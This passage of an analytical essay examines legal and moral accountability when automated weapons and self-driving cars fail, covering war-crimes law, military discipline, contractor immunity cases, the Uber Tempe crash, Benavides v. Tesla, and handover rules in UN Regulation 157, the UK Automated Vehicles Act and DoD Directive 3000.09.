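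Devitt's title refers to three kinds of soldier. "Bad apples" deliberately commit crimes, and "mad apples" have lost the ability to make decisions in war. "Cooked apples" are good soldiers whom the military has put in an impossible position, such as supervising systems they can't properly question. She argues that cooked apples risk moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling ethically compromised by what they have done in war.

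She describes two ways working with AI could cause it. Operators may see their targets so closely and for so long that killing them violates their own beliefs. They may also become moral crumple zones, blamed by others or by themselves for a failure they could not have caused without the technology around them. The Navy punished nobody over the Vincennes, but the mistake stayed with the operator who could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind.

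Devitt argues for this second route but doesn't measure it. She cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of pilots of remotely piloted aircraft had post-traumatic stress disorder. That is a different condition, and the figure doesn't separate pilots who had been blamed for something from those who hadn't. She also stresses that most such pilots suffer neither moral injury nor post-traumatic stress. A proper test would follow crews after accidents and compare those who were blamed with those who weren't, allowing for how much harm each accident caused.

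Any remedy has to leave operators feeling some responsibility, because feeling none would give them the moral buffer Cummings feared. Devitt wants soldiers to be morally engaged in their decisions without taking on more responsibility than their role justifies. She suggests interviewing operators about each point in a decision to find out where they felt free to use their own judgment, where they felt capable and where they felt responsible.

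Armed forces could do these interviews during exercises, before any accident. If crews consistently reported that they had no real choice in the last ten seconds, designers would have a reason to change the system. A later board of inquiry would also have evidence, unbiased by hindsight, about how much control the operators had.

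## Who can be held legally answerable for a wrongful engagement?

A person can deserve blame for a mistaken shot without having broken any law, and each branch of law sets its own test. A criminal court needs proof of what the defendant knew or intended, while a superior can write a reprimand with far less proof. In the United States, families who sue the government or the weapon's maker may never get a court to consider what went wrong.

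### The operator and the war-crimes court

War-crimes law mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, so it doesn't normally cover mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns therefore fall outside it. The Vincennes shootdown differs because the people on the airliner were civilians.

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, which means seeing a risk and going ahead anyway. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, writes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary international law, the unwritten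 rules that bind all states.

An honest mistake rules out a war crime under either standard, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. In one of Heller's examples, a soldier destroys a Red Cross ambulance, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank. No court could convict the soldier of a war crime.

The table applies these standards to an operator who fires on an airliner. The last column covers dereliction of duty, an offence in US military law that requires only negligence.

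| What the operator believes | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime under customary law? | Dereliction of duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it is an airliner | Yes | Yes | Yes, though far graver charges would apply |
| Thinks it may be an airliner and fires anyway | Probably not | Sometimes | Probably |
| Honestly thinks it is a fighter, but skipped an easy check | No | No | Possibly |
| Honestly thinks it is a fighter, after every check there was time for | No | No | No |

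General Crist criticised the air-defence adviser on Vincennes, who had not checked the console in front of him. That criticism would put the adviser in the third row, while Fogarty's account of Captain Rogers puts the captain closer to the last row.

The US military used similar reasoning about the hospital in Kunduz. General Joseph Votel, then head of CENTCOM, said in 2016 that the attack was not a war crime because the people involved had not known they were striking a hospital. The penalties were administrative.

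### When the crime would be doing nothing

Under supervisory control, the operator's mistake is often a failure to act. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has asked whether failing to stop an autonomous weapon can be a war crime. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians.

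The answer depends partly on how the law defines the crime. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a person can apparently commit a crime by omission only if the law defines that crime by its result. The ICC's Rome Statute defines the crime by conduct, directing an attack against civilians, while the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, require death or serious injury. An operator who watched the weapon attack the bus and did nothing might therefore be guilty under a national law based on the 1977 treaty, but not before the ICC.

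Prosecutors would still have to prove that the operator knew what was happening and could have stopped it. The first is hard to prove when the system fails without alerting the operator, and the second when the operator has very little time to act. If the system announced the handover with ten minutes to spare and gave the operator correct information, the operator would have neither excuse.

### The commander and the missing crime

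Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The standard of knowledge is lower here. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander meets it if they should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior, such as a manager at a defence company, must have known about them or consciously disregarded clear information.

But the commander's guilt depends on somebody else's crime. If software mistakes an airliner for a fighter and nobody involved had the necessary intent, knowledge or recklessness, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Heller accepts this. Oddly, commanders can therefore be guilty when they should have known about murderous soldiers, but usually not when they should have known about faulty software. If the commander knew about the fault and used the weapon anyway, prosecutors could try to prove direct responsibility, but they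 would again have to meet the higher standard.

Navies use "command responsibility" in a broader sense. US Navy Regulations make captains responsible for their ships even when they are not on the bridge. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a captain whose crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep. She loses her command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Losing command can end a career, but it isn't a criminal conviction and doesn't imply one.

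### Does the law leave a gap?

Human Rights Watch and Sparrow see these limits as an argument against autonomous weapons. Heller replies that existing law can hold more of the people behind the machine accountable than they suppose, and that where it can't, it usually can't hold human soldiers accountable either.

Heller's first argument, which concerns the problem of many hands, is that involving more people makes it more likely that at least one of them knew about the danger. He imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

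That example has a weakness, because aiding normally requires someone else to commit a crime, and the officer hasn't committed one. A prosecutor might argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, but the programmer knew only that the software sometimes confuses uniforms, not that it would kill these policemen.

Heller is more convincing about repeated failures. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance the next time. Heller also points out that prosecutors don't always need to identify the culprit to convict a commander. In Naser Orić's case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

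Heller's main argument compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, who also kill civilians by accident and cannot be convicted of a war crime for it. If a soldier fires at an ammunition depot and dozens of civilians arrive while the missile is in flight, nobody has committed a crime. So for Heller, the important question is whether autonomous weapons will make such errors more often than people do.

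An invented example shows why critics might not accept that question. Suppose human crews mistakenly attack civilians ten times in a war, two of those times through recklessness, and machines in the same war would do it six times, with nobody reckless. With machines, the number of attacks nobody can answer for in court falls from eight to six, which is what matters to Heller. But the proportion rises from 80% to 100%, and a critic who thinks every wrongful killing needs a responsible person may care more about that.

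Bo's work gives a reason to expect the proportion to rise. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* reports her view that people working with machines would often not meet even a lower standard of intent, such as accepting a foreseen risk. Automation changes what those involved understand about the attack. An operator who has learned to trust the display may never have the suspicion that recklessness requires.

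Heller's comparison also leaves out military discipline. Discipline for a soldier's honest mistake at least falls on the person who made it, but when a machine misclassifies a target, only someone who failed to correct the error can be disciplined. So even if a war-crimes court would treat the two mistakes alike, they can have very different consequences for the people involved.

### How little discipline requires

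Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, American service members are guilty of dereliction if they neglect, even through ordinary carelessness, a duty that they knew about or reasonably should have known about. Alfredo Sanchez, the commander of the McCain, pleaded guilty to dereliction in 2018.

The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, excludes failures caused by ineptitude from the offence. Its example is a recruit who tries earnestly throughout rifle training but still fails to qualify with the weapon. A Patriot operator whom the Army never taught about false tracks could make a similar defence.

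That defence matters most at a trial, though, and most discipline never reaches one. A superior can reprimand an officer, or remove a captain after losing confidence in them, without proving an offence in court. Commanders can also impose "nonjudicial punishment", such as a loss of pay, for minor offences. A soldier on land can usually refuse it and demand a court-martial, but a sailor attached to a ship can't, so the crews of Aegis ships have less protection than the crews of Patriot batteries.

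### Suing the government and the makers of Aegis

Heirs of some of those who died on Flight 655 sued the US government for operating the Vincennes negligently and several companies over the design of Aegis. One of the companies was RCA, where Matt Jaffe had argued for a better altitude display more than a decade earlier. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of both claims.

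The claim against the government failed because of an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act. The act allows people to sue the government for negligence, but not over the military's combat activities in "time of war". The judges decided that the exception covered undeclared wars and applied no matter how carelessly the military had chosen its target.

They gave three reasons for the exception. Congress didn't want the fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle. War harms so many innocent people that compensating only the victims of negligence would make little sense. And few Americans would want to punish service members for actions they took to save their own lives.

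The companies had no immunity of their own, but the judges blocked the claim against them too. They held that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people targeted by authorised force in wartime. They applied this to the airliner partly because it had "failed to communicate its civilian status" to the cruiser. It hadn't answered the radio warnings, but Fogarty had found that it was transmitting a civilian identification code.

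The reasoning is also weaker for designers than for crews, because an engineer choosing a display in the 1970s had years to be careful, while a captain under attack may need to act boldly. The case ended before trial, so no jury considered whether the displays were defective.

### When the customer approved the design

The US Supreme Court created a broader defence for military suppliers in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), six days before the Vincennes fired. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash at sea but drowned in the aircraft. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

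By five votes to four, the Court ruled that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the government chooses the design, and that people can't sue it over such choices. If they could sue the contractor instead, it would refuse to build the design or charge more for it. The defence wouldn't normally cover a standard model that the government had ordered by number, or a feature that wasn't in the specifications.

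Raytheon's claim that Patriot had performed as designed would therefore also help it in court. If the Army approved the criteria that classified the Tornado as a missile, the first two conditions look easy to meet. The third may be too, because operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. The defence would be much weaker for a software bug that nobody had approved.

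Under *Feres*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, families of service members also can't use the Federal Tort Claims Act to sue over injuries that service members suffer in the course of their duties. Lieutenant White's father said he didn't want anyone punished, but he couldn't have sued the Army for negligence even if he had wanted to.

A California court went further in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993). An American missile had killed six Marines in the Gulf War, and their families claimed that a manufacturing defect had sent it off course. Governments don't approve manufacturing defects, but the judge still dismissed the case. He thought a trial would expose secrets about the missile, and that the threat of lawsuits might slow wartime weapons production.

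The judge also thought the government could control bad contractors by ending their contracts or prosecuting them. That threat is less credible when only one company can maintain the weapon.

### A narrower shield since 2026

In April 2026 the Supreme Court limited how far contractors can defend themselves on the grounds that an injury happened in a war zone. The case, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, suffered permanent injuries. An Army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required.

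The Court voted six to three to allow Hencely's lawsuit to continue. Federal law doesn't block such a claim when the government neither ordered nor authorised what the contractor did.

The majority did not discuss *Koohi*, so the effect on weapons makers is uncertain. The military itself decided to fire at Flight 655, and a court could still treat a lawsuit over the shooting as an attack on that decision. *Bentzlin* looks harder to defend, since the military hadn't asked for a missile with a manufacturing defect. A claim that targeting software departed from its approved specifications might also have a better chance now. But the government could still withhold the evidence as a state secret.

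Justice Alito's dissent describes a possible side effect. Fluor had said it would use what lawyers call the "empty chair" strategy and try to blame the military, which was immune and would not be a defendant. In a lawsuit over a weapon, a manufacturer might use the same strategy to blame the crew. It might equally blame the officials who wrote the requirements, which could bring out facts about procurement that a military inquiry would not have examined.

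Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their approach to risk and pricing. The Court in *Boyle* expected lawsuits to raise prices and treated this as a reason to shield contractors from them. This financial pressure could also be a benefit if it gives contractors a reason to find faults before a crew does.

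### What differs in Britain and Afghanistan

British soldiers' families have more room to sue their own government. In March 2003, two days after the loss of the Tornado, a British Challenger tank in Iraq fired on another by mistake and killed members of its crew. Claimants argued that the Ministry of Defence had failed to provide equipment and training that would have helped crews recognise friendly tanks. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let these claims go ahead.

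Britain also protects the military from negligence claims over combat, but the majority interpreted that protection narrowly, so it didn't automatically cover decisions about equipment and training that officials had made far from the battlefield. The claimants still had to prove negligence, and the judges warned lower courts against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces. Even so, the ruling allowed a court to examine the decisions that matter most in Ding's account of military software, which an American family would have found it very hard to get a court to do.

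The law of the country where an accident happens may also matter. Alito warned that Hencely's case might have to be decided under Afghan law. As he describes it, Afghanistan's 1977 civil code requires only that a person whose fault harms someone pay compensation. He saw this as a reason to block the lawsuit, because American judges would struggle to work out the details of Afghan law.

### Payment without an admission

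International law treats the acts of a country's armed forces as acts of the state. A state that breaks the law of war owes reparation, and the victims' government doesn't have to prove that any individual was guilty. But lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake about a target.

States can avoid that dispute by paying voluntarily. In a separate opinion in *Koohi*, Judge Kleinfeld noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates but had deliberately not acknowledged wrongdoing. Iran had meanwhile taken its own case to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, an average of about $249,000 per victim. It again admitted no legal liability, and no court ruled on who or what had been at fault.

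The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a more systematic remedy in her 2016 article *War Torts*. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of a crime. In her view, the state that used the weapon should then have to pay, even if nobody was careless. She compared this with the rules that make people liable for unusually dangerous activities even when they take every precaution.

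War torts would help operators, because victims wouldn't need to show that a person at a console had done anything wrong. They would also give the state a financial reason to demand better designs. But states would have to agree to the proposal and then pay, and the settlement over Flight 655 suggests that the sums would be small compared with the cost of a modern warship. War torts also wouldn't help the families of service members killed by friendly fire, since they aren't victims of a violation of the law of war.

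### Is discipline the cheapest accountability left?

Under these rules, the easiest way for a military to show that somebody has answered for an accident is to discipline the crew. Criminal courts require intent or knowledge, *Boyle* protects manufacturers whose designs the government approved, and the officials who approved those designs are safe from negligence suits. A reprimand requires little more than a superior's decision.

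Time adds to the imbalance. A US court-martial usually can't try an offence more than five years old, and the limit for nonjudicial punishment is two years. Crews make their mistakes on the day of the accident, but programme officials may have made theirs decades earlier. Even where no time limit applies, many of those officials will have retired.

The shootdowns and the McCain collision partly support this. Every known penalty or proposed penalty for an individual was military discipline. Most were for people in the units involved, although after the McCain collision the Navy also removed commanders above the ship, including the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet. But the Tornado and Vincennes cases ended with no penalty, and the F/A-18 case apparently did too. Ease alone can't explain why the military punished anyone, since punishing nobody would have been easier. The legal shields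 help explain why the penalties were disciplinary, but not why only some cases led to them.

It is also hard to show that the shields cause the discipline. Navies removed captains after collisions long before ships had software, so the McCain's officers would probably have lost their jobs even if Northrop Grumman had been easy to sue. In *Hencely*, Army investigators put most of the blame on a contractor even though the appeals court responsible for the case then gave contractors broad protection.

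The 2026 ruling may allow a better test of whether legal protection for contractors pushes blame towards crews. If such protection does have this effect, military investigators should begin to write more about contractors' mistakes, now that victims can use such findings in court. But investigators might instead prefer to write about the crew, to avoid exposing a key supplier to a lawsuit and the government's own decisions to a jury.

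## How have road laws and courts treated last-second takeovers?

People injured in a crash can sue a carmaker over the car's design, and the carmaker doesn't have the protection that *Boyle* gives to weapons makers. A jury can divide the fault between the driver and the company. Road law is also unusually explicit about handbacks. It sets a minimum warning time in seconds and specifies what the car must do if nobody responds.

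Car companies blamed drivers long before cars could steer themselves. Kroll and colleagues recall that Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry-sponsored view that crashes were isolated cases of human recklessness. With automation, drivers can also be blamed for failing to catch the car's mistakes.

### The Uber crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

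| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not as being in the car's path |
| 1.5 | She is "other" again and partly in the car's path, so the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle fully in the car's path, and it is too late to steer around her; a one-second delay on braking begins |
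| 0.2 | The delay ends and an alert sounds as the car starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel, which disengages the automation |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg as she walked across the road, it stopped using the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. The software also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

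Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. During that second, the software checked the hazard again, and the driver was supposed to take over if the hazard was real. But the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so within Uber's limits could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

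The crash was therefore a silent failure until the last 0.2 seconds, when it became an announced handover, too late for anyone to take over the car. Uber's one-second delay had begun with only 1.2 seconds left before impact. As in the invented missile engagement, the designers had let the machine use up the time the human needed to respond.

### What the driver and the company could have done

Vasquez didn't need the alert, because she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. The NTSB worked out that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The average takeover in the simulator studies took about 2.7 seconds, so some attentive drivers might also have been too slow to stop in time.

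Vasquez was not attentive. The car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

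The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Its detailed findings about the company are damning:

- Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.
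- In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.
- Uber could check videos of its drivers but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. It fired nine and retrained the others.
- Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

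The phone violations are especially important because they gave Uber good evidence that its last safeguard was unreliable before it relied on it to make up for the missing braking. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. The investigators called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had become complacent too, since they had removed the second crew member when the tests seemed to be going well.

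The NTSB says in the same report that it does not assign fault or blame. US law also bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But few people who read that a driver's distraction was the "probable cause" of a death will take it as a neutral statement about causation.

### One person prosecuted

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, that county's attorney wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

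Polk returned the case to the first office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". That was a sensible question about Vasquez, but once Polk had ruled out charges against Uber, the criminal case no longer had to cover what Uber's managers should have seen in their own videos.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist reported that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer said a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

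They both had a point. Vasquez had a clear view, a few seconds to act and a rule against using her phone, so she had far more control than the Patriot officer. A driver who killed someone in an ordinary car while looking at a phone might also be prosecuted, and her sentence was not especially harsh by that standard. So the conviction alone doesn't show that she got more blame than she deserved. The better evidence for a moral crumple zone is that she was the only one prosecuted, although Uber had more time and information than she did and had removed two safeguards that might have made up for her inattention.

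### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Claims Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the SUV. McGee told police, "I ran the stop sign and hit the guy's car" (WYSU, 2025).

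Tesla usually blames the driver in such cases, and this defense has sometimes worked. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. The jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not been using the car, so Tesla could not blame them for the crash.

The judge, Beth Bloom, dismissed some of the claims before the trial but let the plaintiffs argue for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. She said a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025).

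In August 2025 the jury found Autopilot defective and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $329 million, Law360 reported, of which $200 million was punitive damages and $129 million was compensation. Tesla's third of the compensation was about $43 million, which brought its total to $243 million with the punitive damages. McGee's share would have been about $86 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

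The jurors held the driver more responsible than the manufacturer, as did the participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment. But the jurors could blame him heavily without clearing the company. In the Arizona criminal case, by contrast, the only question left was whether to convict the driver.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending on its case page in August. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's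 share of the compensation.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for free enterprise, argues in its brief that Tesla should not owe any punitive damages at all. It says that Autopilot met industry standards, that Tesla had tried to reduce misuse, and that the driver bore most of the fault. It also notes that the plaintiffs went to trial only on strict liability, which requires a defective product but no wrongdoing, and that the jury made no specific findings about how culpable Tesla was. This objection is reasonable, because it's hard to know exactly what conduct the $200 million was meant to punish.

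The argument about the driver's share of the fault is more worrying. If a company were safe from punishment whenever somebody else was mostly to blame, a design that encouraged drivers to stop paying attention could help protect the company that sold it. The law itself would then create a moral crumple zone, because the company would be safer the more the jury blamed the inattentive driver.

### Ten seconds, and then the car stops

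The people in the driving seat in Tempe and Key Largo were both supposed to watch the road the whole time. Different rules apply to cars that let the driver stop watching. The best known is UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from 2020 and covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Countries that apply the regulation, which do not include the United States, use it to approve new car models.

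When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a warning called a "transition demand", which must become more intense within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down, turns on its hazard lights and stops. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before doing this, but it may begin at once if the system or the car has a severe fault.

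The car must keep driving itself during those ten seconds. If a collision becomes imminent, the system must brake or take other emergency action rather than leave this to a driver who has only just looked up. Uber's software, by contrast, held back its braking in an emergency so that the driver could take over.

Some people in the Department for Transport's simulator study needed more than ten seconds to take back control. Under the UN rule, the car stops if the driver takes too long, rather than continuing with nobody driving. This makes a slow response less dangerous, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

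### Britain's user-in-charge

The UN regulation sets requirements for the car, but it doesn't determine whether the driver has committed a crime. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company that vouched for the system. The user is still responsible for things such as insurance and making sure everyone wears a seat belt.

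After a transition demand, this immunity lasts until the time allowed for taking over runs out. The law then treats the user as the driver, even if they haven't touched the wheel. Under the act, the car should also cope safely if the user doesn't respond, so the protection doesn't end while the car is out of control.

In effect, the act settles in advance when the operator's time to respond began and whether it was long enough, questions that boards of inquiry argue over after an accident. A user who crashes three seconds into a longer transition period does not have to prove that three seconds was too short.

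But under the act, a car doesn't count as self-driving if someone has to monitor it or the road in order to intervene immediately. Vasquez and McGee would have had no immunity, because they were responsible for monitoring. People who supervise a car keep the ordinary duties of a driver, because if they had immunity too, nobody would have a legal duty to watch a car that can't be trusted to drive alone. As a result, the people most at risk of becoming moral crumple zones get the least help.

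The act became law in May 2024, but most of the system it creates depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027, with some pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no private motorist can rely on the immunity yet.

### Do cars switch themselves off to shift the blame?

Some critics of Tesla suspect that Autopilot disengages just before a crash so the company can say a human was driving. The timing, at least, is well documented. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

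The automated system wasn't controlling the car in Tempe at the moment of impact either, because Vasquez had disengaged it 0.02 seconds earlier by turning the wheel. A report that a human was in control when the car hit Herzberg would have been true but misleading.

Since 2021, NHTSA's crash reporting order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. If the order covered only crashes in which the automation was still on at impact, it would exclude those in which the automation disengaged one second earlier. At 62 mph, a car travels about 28 metres in that second, well short of the distance it needs to stop.

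The 30-second window also includes crashes that the automation had nothing to do with. If a driver switches the automation off, drives normally for 25 seconds and then hits a lamp post, that crash can count, so the figures don't measure how many crashes automation caused. The window is meant to make sure that investigators hear about the relevant crashes.

No public evidence shows that engineers programmed any car to disengage in order to shift the blame. A late disengagement can happen because a frightened driver brakes or grabs the wheel, the emergency braking takes over, or the system reaches a situation it can't handle. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, drivers had often started to act before the automation went off. Disengaging just before a crash would also be a poor way to shift blame, since Tesla has said that it counts a crash as involving Autopilot if the system was on within the last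 five seconds before impact.

Sometimes the driver did override the system. In 2026 the NTSB found that a Tesla driver fully pressed the accelerator before crashing into a house in Texas and killing a 76-year-old woman, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported. Investigators needed data to establish this, because they couldn't tell from the word "disengaged" whether the driver or the software acted first.

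That data can be hard to get when it belongs to the company being sued. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* accused Tesla of hiding or losing key evidence from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, a repost of a news story. The UN regulation leaves less room for such disputes by requiring the car to record each transition demand, emergency manoeuvre and deactivation, including how the driver overrode the system.

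However, a design can shift blame even if the company had no bad motive. If a company designs its software to hand control to a person in the hardest situations, that person will be nominally in control during many of the worst crashes. Uber said its one-second delay was meant to reduce the risk of false alarms, and there is no reason to doubt that, but the delay still left Vasquez as the only safeguard.

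### What carries over to weapons

The records and the counting method are the easiest parts to copy. A military could log every mode change, alert and override, and count an engagement as automated if the machine had been in control shortly before it. This requires working recorders but no new technology. The battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown reportedly lacked working recorders.

A fixed minimum warning is harder to apply to weapons. In the invented engagement, a ten-second minimum would allow a handover with the slower missile but forbid one with the faster missile, which left the operator only 9 seconds. The designers would then have to choose in advance whether the weapon should fire or hold fire on its own. This might be more honest than giving the decision to someone who can't make it in time.

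That choice is also much worse than the one a car designer faces, because air defence has no default as safe as stopping a car. If a driver doesn't respond, the car can nearly always stop, which is usually safer than carrying on, so road rules can be lenient toward drivers who are slow to respond.

An armed force could adapt Britain's immunity by ruling out disciplining an operator for anything that happened before a stated number of seconds had passed, except deliberate wrongdoing. It would have to extend the immunity to people whose job is to monitor the machine, because the British model excludes them and a Patriot crew does that job in automatic mode.

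After *Koohi*, the division of fault in *Benavides* has no real American military equivalent. Tesla also has millions of cars on the road and learns from their crashes, while air defences rarely fire in war, so a danger in how they hand over control can go unnoticed for years.

The UN regulation and the British act do little about silent failures, because they protect a slow driver only after the car issues a transition demand. To limit the danger, the UN regulation allows this kind of automation only in conditions where the car can be expected to handle emergencies by itself. A military that followed the same principle would not allow automatic fire in airspace where the computer could not reliably tell aircraft from missiles, and in 2003 this would have ruled it out over most of Iraq.

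## Do military handback requirements serve safety or legal cover?

The UN regulation on self-driving cars normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over. Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, sets no minimum time. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The people who design and test the weapon decide how long the operator has to reply.

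### What the American directive requires

The latest public text of the requirements dates from January 2023. By early December, the deadline in the presidential memorandum had passed, but no update was public. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the memorandum calls for a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI, so the 2023 requirements may not last.

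The Department of Defense's 2012 text required a weapon in difficulty to "seek" more input from its operator. The 2023 text improved this by changing "seek" to "obtain". Read literally, the old wording allowed a weapon to request input, receive none and continue, while the new wording requires it to stop if nobody responds. The drafters may not have intended this, but a designer who follows the new wording will build in a safe default.

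Other wording became softer. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, pointed out that testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave as intended, and now must "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The new phrase is arguably more accurate, since testing can't guarantee how a weapon will behave, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is enough.

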